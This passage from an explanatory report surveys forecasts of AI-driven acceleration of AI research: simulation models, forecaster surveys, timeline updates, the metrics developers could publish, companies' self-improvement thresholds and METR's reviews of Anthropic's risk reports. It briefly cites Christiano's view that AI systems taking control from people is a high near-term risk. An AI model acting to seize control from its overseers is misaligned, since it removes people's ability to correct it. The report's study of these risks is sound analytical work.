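Progress accelerates until r falls below 1 in the fifth month. It then slows, but at the end of the year software is still improving five times as fast as before automation.

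Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time drawing the four inputs at random from their ranges. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. The same amounts of progress happened within four months in 41% and 12% of the runs. They round the one-year results to about 60% and 20%.

Two of the four inputs cause most of the spread. The next table shows the years of progress made in the first year as each input changes in turn and the others stay at their middle values.

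| Input changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Returns to research (r) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Returns to parallel labor (p) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The initial speed-up and r matter far more than the other inputs. When r is 3.6, software reaches its assumed limit before the year is over, which is why that figure is exactly 11. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits their most uncertain input, but it matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes, because a company can't make ten years of progress if software is only eight years from its limit.

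### Guesses that look like measurements

The simulations' 57% figure depends heavily on ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose by judgment. To make three years of progress in one year, software has to average six times its old pace. Their range for the initial speed-up, 2 to 32, gives a 60% chance of starting above six before any simulation is run, which is already close to the final answer. With a range of 1 to 16, that chance would be 35%.

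Davidson and Houlden concede most of this. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations, describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They also put the model online so anyone can enter different inputs. They still defend the broad conclusion that AI progress over the first year could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

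The upper end of that conclusion is better supported, since thirty years of progress would take about 30 factors of ten, nearly twice the highest limit they could justify. The lower end is weaker. They got similar results from a version with retraining delays and another in which AI takes over research gradually, but those versions changed the model's structure and didn't test its input ranges.

### Asking forecasters directly

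METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study that collected probabilities from 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests. Five of the experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power and software efficiency. If a developer uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold speed-up. If it grew tenfold a year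 in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period.

| Median probability of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median but barely changed the experts'. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long AI research tasks, because many already expected that to happen by 2027. The expert forecasters thought a threefold speed-up would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

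Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told them to assume a tenfold speed-up. Experts mostly took a threefold speed-up to mean that AI had become generally as capable as people, while superforecasters pointed to physical limits and human intervention.

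On several questions, answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could have changed a median a lot. The experts' 20% is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, because the 60% applies only if AI has already taken over all the research. The 20% also accounts for the chance that this doesn't happen in time, and it requires the faster pace to last two years.

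### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of that scenario. It estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

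They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
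|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

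The dates agree fairly well, but several of the five methods use the same few sources, so the agreement is weaker support than five independent methods would give. The February date also comes from the few model runs that remain. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The remaining runs had unusually fast settings, and if the model itself is wrong, so are they. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach firm conclusions.

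Others who expect rapid progress are less sure of the year. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world gradually enough for people to see it coming. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which reproduces his November lectures, he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, but he does not say how many times faster. His main subject is the risk that AI systems take control from people. He thinks this risk is high within three years, and he says no quantitative model or set of similar past cases can supply a probability for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly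 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the field still think such extreme risks are years away, not months.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could arrive as early as 2027. He cites METR's report and OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of coding agents. Among the heaviest tenth of users, daily use rose from around $1,000 at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Those figures show that researchers rely on agents more, but they don't measure how much more the researchers discover.

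Patel's other reason is AI's progress in mathematics, which OpenAI says now includes solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do because they care whether a method works, not why. That is a good argument for the parts of AI research that have a clear score. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed at research that had no clear score.

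Naam expects slower progress. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. His evidence and METR's could both be right if Anthropic sped up more than OpenAI or if benchmark gains only partly carry over to real work.

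In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported even slower forecasts. The median expert put artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives before 2100, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Neither group forecast the speed-up itself, but those dates are hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up in the next few years. The panel answered before METR's report, so its next survey will show whether the new evidence changed its view.

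### What forecasters expected for 2026

The AI Futures Project has the longest public record on this question, and its forecasts have erred in both directions. By its own grading, which commenters on the blog Second Thoughts discuss, uplift had at one point reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted for that date. Benchmark scores and data center construction were much closer to the predictions.

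In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast date for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo then gave a date of "around 2030" and said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

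The forecast dates soon moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident. METR's report came out less than three months later, and Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

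People outside the group also expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before.

In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026 and forecast that it would make it 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest figures. With Greenblatt's exponent for labor, and with software supplying 70% of progress, a 2.5-fold uplift would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. The respondents' forecast for March 2027 therefore implies a smaller speed-up than METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026.

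Greenblatt's forecast may not have been wrong, because at the bottom of METR's range, AI alone would be making progress only 1.24 times as fast, which is what he expected. But he did underestimate something related. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that he expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times longer, and he raised his forecast of the pace of progress in 2026.

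### What the misses show

The speed-up is hard to forecast partly because it can grow quickly. Lifland and colleagues tested their model against an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The part above 1 therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, or 3.5-fold. If it kept growing at that rate, the speed-up would be 9.6 by November 2027. If the figure for May was really 1.3, the same method gives 4.8. An error of 0.1 in one rough estimate thus halves the forecast for November 2027, and METR's range for October alone is much wider than that, from 1.3 to 3.

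The misses also show that a forecaster can be too confident in a model even when the model gives a wide range. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that a model was right. The model gave November's result a 4% chance, and she thought the result had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the result, she should be only 47% sure of the model. She should not discard it, because results that a sound model gives a 4% chance will sometimes happen.

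Several forecasters' estimates proved too low in 2026, but these misses are closer to one piece of evidence than several. The forecasters were all surprised by the same company in the same year, and by a single estimate that outsiders can't fully check. This can't show that forecasters are generally too cautious, especially since the AI Futures Project had recently overestimated uplift.

The year also provides little evidence about forecasts that begin at full automation. Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate applies only after AI has replaced every researcher, which has not happened. The METR pilot's question about a threefold speed-up stays open until 2029. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt judged Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 unlikely to come true, and that date is only now approaching.

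Very capable AI could arrive early even if self-improvement had not been fast. In 2020 Cotra used the growth of computing power to estimate when AI would match people, and arrived at the 2050s. Davidson added self-improvement to that approach in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even 2043 now looks late, although self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect when the post appeared. The forecast dates were too late for other reasons, so it would be a mistake to explain the error by raising the estimate of the speed-up.

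## What developers can and cannot measure before the threshold

Outside forecasters have to guess most of their inputs. An AI company could replace many of those guesses with figures from its own records. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like companies to publish, and they name three big unknowns. The first is how fast software efficiency grows inside the companies. The second is how research spending is divided between people, experiments and inference (the computing power that runs finished AI systems, in this case as researchers). The third is how much AI contributes to research, and AI's share of technical advances would help show this.

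| Figure | What a forecaster needs it for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | r, the returns to research | the company, already |
| Spending on people, experiments and inference | growth of research input, and so r | the company, once it sorts its accounts by purpose |
| AI's share of technical advances | how much more capable AI adds to research | nobody yet, but a company could collect it |
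| Gain from giving researchers a better model | the same | nobody yet, but a company could run a trial |
| How well labor replaces chips | whether chips will hold AI researchers back | nobody yet, and a company could test only a limited range |
| Returns when AI does all the research | the speed after full automation | nobody until then |

### Figures a company already has

Outsiders can't estimate software efficiency well because companies have published little since 2024 about how much computing power their models take to train. A company knows how much each of its own runs used. It can also train a model to last year's level with this year's methods and measure how much less computing power that takes. Anthropic keeps such records. The list of METR's data that thezvi quotes includes the company's past efficiency figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and separate figures for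 how fully it uses its chips and how efficiently its finished models run. If a company repeated the measurement at several sizes of training run, it could also find out how much its own progress depends on scale.

Research spending is harder to isolate. Headcount includes people who do no research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for staff numbers split by seniority and by researchers and engineers. They found no public data on what companies spend on inference for research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 12% of the computing power behind the company's AI-driven AI research went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Anthropic must have something close to its own data on this, because it would need the total to calculate that percentage.

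Even a small inference bill can change the forecast. The company in the earlier example spends a third of its research budget on salaries and the rest on experiments, and has an r of 1.07. If inference averages 5% of spending, taken out of the experiments' share, and grows 100-fold in the year, research input grows 3.3-fold instead of 2.8-fold, and r falls to 0.92. Growth of 100-fold is plausible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its coding agents grew that much in six months.

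Cunningham and colleagues also show how to estimate the loop's strength from inference spending. They count AI labor as the number of AI researchers, adjusted for how capable each one is. Published estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. Multiplying that by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. If the share is 10%, one point adds 1.5% to 3%, far below the roughly 15% at which they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself. To reach 15%, inference would have to take half the research budget at the higher estimate and all of it at the lower one.

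The same calculation can check a staff survey. The 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues derived from Anthropic's survey would be right only if inference took 30% to 60% of research spending. If the real share is much lower, then either the staff overestimated their gains or a point of capability is worth more than the published estimates imply. The published estimates are shaky because they combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. A company could redo them with its current models.

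### Figures a company could collect

To find AI's share of technical advances, a company would log every improvement it adopts, how much the improvement helped, and where it came from. METR saw records at Anthropic that credit progress to particular members of staff, which is part of what such a log would need. Dividing the credit is the hard part. Suppose a company adopts 20 improvements in a quarter, and AI thought of 4 of them and wrote the code for 18. AI's share is 20% if the company counts ideas and 90% if it counts code.

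Anthropic's R&D Automation Index handles the same ambiguity by grading each piece of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. The 26% that Claude leads is work at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today reports that AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but has not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The grades describe how people and AI divide the work but don't measure what the work achieved, so Claude could lead a quarter of it and produce anywhere from a tenth to half of the gains.

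Code output is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to researchers' productivity. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's claim for the second quarter was eight times, on a slightly different baseline. The formula that gives a researcher uplift of 2.8 from eight times as much code would give 6.7 from 45 times as much. It's more likely that much of the new code matters little than that researchers became more than twice as productive in a single quarter.

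A better method would be a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability, which Cunningham and colleagues call for. A company could randomly assign teams to its newest model or the previous one. Both groups would keep their AI tools, so the trial might avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, in which developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Dividing the gain by the number of index points between the two models would directly give the effect of one point. The trial would have to run until research results came in, and a company might not want half its teams on an older model for that long.

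To measure the trade-off between labor and chips, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey, which would be cheaper than an experiment. The company would ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. An answer of 1.74 times as much with both would imply a λ of 0.8. But to estimate σ, the answers about doubling only one input would have to be very precise. If labor and chips matter equally, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 41% when σ is 1.

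They would also like to see how AI systems perform on real problems in training language models, and what each extra dollar buys when spent on AI agents, people or mixed teams. A company could give the same problem to 1, 10 and 100 copies of its best agent. If ten copies made progress five times as fast as one, λ for that agent would be about 0.7. If 100 copies were only ten times as fast as one, λ would be falling as the team grew.

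A test like that would partly fill the gap left by records of human research, which can't show how much AI researchers duplicate one another's work. But it measures the agent the company has now. After the threshold, more copies of a more capable system would do the research, on software that earlier systems had already improved. People would also stop choosing the problems, and the company can't observe the effect of that until it happens.

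### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for AI-driven research. A company can cross these while people still do much of the research, so they differ from the capability threshold. Each one relies on the company being able to measure something.

Anthropic set its threshold at what SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". To apply it, the company needs to know its pace before AI began to help, its current pace on the same scale, and how much of the difference is due to AI. 80,000 Hours describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. If AI has to supply the whole doubling, a company at twice its old pace has not reached the threshold unless AI accounts for all of the gain. METR estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace. At that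 share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI alone added a full year of progress per year.

The policy also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report. Applying the test properly therefore requires forecasting as well as measuring past acceleration.

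The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be OpenAI producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

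The High level depends on uplift, which METR's trials have shown to be hard to measure now that developers won't work without AI. One sign of the Critical level is a speed-up that a company can confirm only afterwards. If OpenAI took three months to confirm a pace five times the old one, the model would by then have made fifteen months of progress at the old pace, putting it a year ahead. The framework also lets the company judge by the model's abilities, which might give an earlier warning but would provide little information about the rate of progress.

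### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR found weaknesses in the staff survey, and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer-grained answer choices, along with other evidence that would show progress earlier.

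METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also wrote a second version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to make, and its verdict on the evidence stayed the same. The lack of public reports is less reassuring for later models, because Anthropic used some of them internally before anyone outside could try them.

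In August Anthropic said publicly that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that it also admitted it was less confident of this than before. Anthropic put its speed-up at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In its November review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

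"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader could equally take it to mean 1.2. A year of progress takes ten months at 1.2 and about six at 1.97, and someone planning safety work would want to know which applies. The public wording conveyed Anthropic's doubt about the threshold but omitted that its best estimate was almost at that threshold.

No measurement now available could have settled which side of the threshold the company was on. METR's estimate from benchmarks had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. How one interprets the trend matters more. 80,000 Hours reports Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he estimates a pace only 1.4 times the old one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's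 main reason for its conclusion, though the main reasons are redacted.

*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the August report showed the capabilities of Anthropic's models growing faster than a straight line, although the company held that it had not reached the threshold. Both can be true. If a company's pace rises from 10 points a year to 15, its line bends upwards, but its speed-up is only 1.5.

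Anthropic warned in a share-sale document of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and in the 10 November version it indicated that the threshold should count as reached, according to Playtech. METR published its assessment between those dates. Anthropic may have been reconsidering anyway, since the analysis Sam McCandlish had promised was also to cover where the company stood against its policy. According to 80,000 Hours, the company based its change of position on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has not announced what it will do, only that it is evaluating the implications.

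### Why a forecast may be missing

Developers make forecasts. At Anthropic, METR had access to forecasts of a future model's results, and it thought the two staff members it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. But no company has published a forecast, with a range and a date, of how fast its progress would be after the threshold. Secrecy is only one of several possible explanations.

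Better tools can take months to produce better models. An idea that AI helped to find in March may go into a training run in June and reach staff in September, so the pace a company measures today partly reflects the AI it was using months ago. Suppose a company measures a speed-up of 1.7, its measurement lags by four months, and the part above 1 is still growing 3.5-fold every six months, as Lifland and colleagues' estimates imply. Its researchers would already be working at a rate that the company will later measure as a speed-up of about 2.6. The lag could also hide a slowdown, for example if the agents had started to run out of improvements.

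Anthropic attributes its redactions to confidentiality, though McCandlish adds, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company is still weighing that decision. His worry about helping rivals is reasonable for much of the wish list. A breakdown of spending by type of experiment would show competitors where Anthropic expects its gains to come from. A single yearly figure for software efficiency, or for inference's share of the research budget, would reveal much less, and Cunningham and colleagues chose measures they thought companies could feasibly share.

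Anthropic has called on other AI companies to regularly publish measurements like its Automation Index. It acknowledges that they have no standard method for this and that AI systems would often be grading AI-generated work. If each company graded its own work by its own rules, a forecaster could still track each one over time, but comparisons between companies would mean little. Outside evaluators who work inside a company can also help, since they can check sensitive figures that the company won't release. McCandlish said METR's assessment illustrates why Anthropic thinks such evaluators are a good idea. But Infobae notes that the public then has to trust the evaluator's judgment more than METR itself would like.

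Companies have financial reasons to skew a forecast in either direction. Anthropic planned to sell shares in November at $70 to $78 each, which would value it at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders intended to sell about $250 million worth of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan that Anthropic gave investors, which includes a claim that the company will lose to rivals without it. If that is right, a forecast of fast progress would help sell the shares.

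The same forecast would also have drawbacks for Anthropic. Its own policy requires it to strengthen its security and its monitoring of AI development when it reaches the threshold, and a prediction of very fast progress could bring in regulators. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the prospectus warns investors that AI may advance the company's models faster than its safety work can keep up. Outsiders can't easily judge which pressure is stronger. Anthropic's public wording in August leaned towards the lower figure, but it later told investors, days before trading was due to begin, that it had crossed its threshold.

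The last reason would remain even if companies published everything. No developer has automated all of its research, so none can check its forecasts of what follows against a past case. Developers can still test their shorter forecasts. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and a company that wrote down its predictions for each one beforehand could have checked all three within four months. Those checks would show whether it can predict its next model while people still direct the research. If its errors grew from one model to the next, that would be a warning that the returns were changing.
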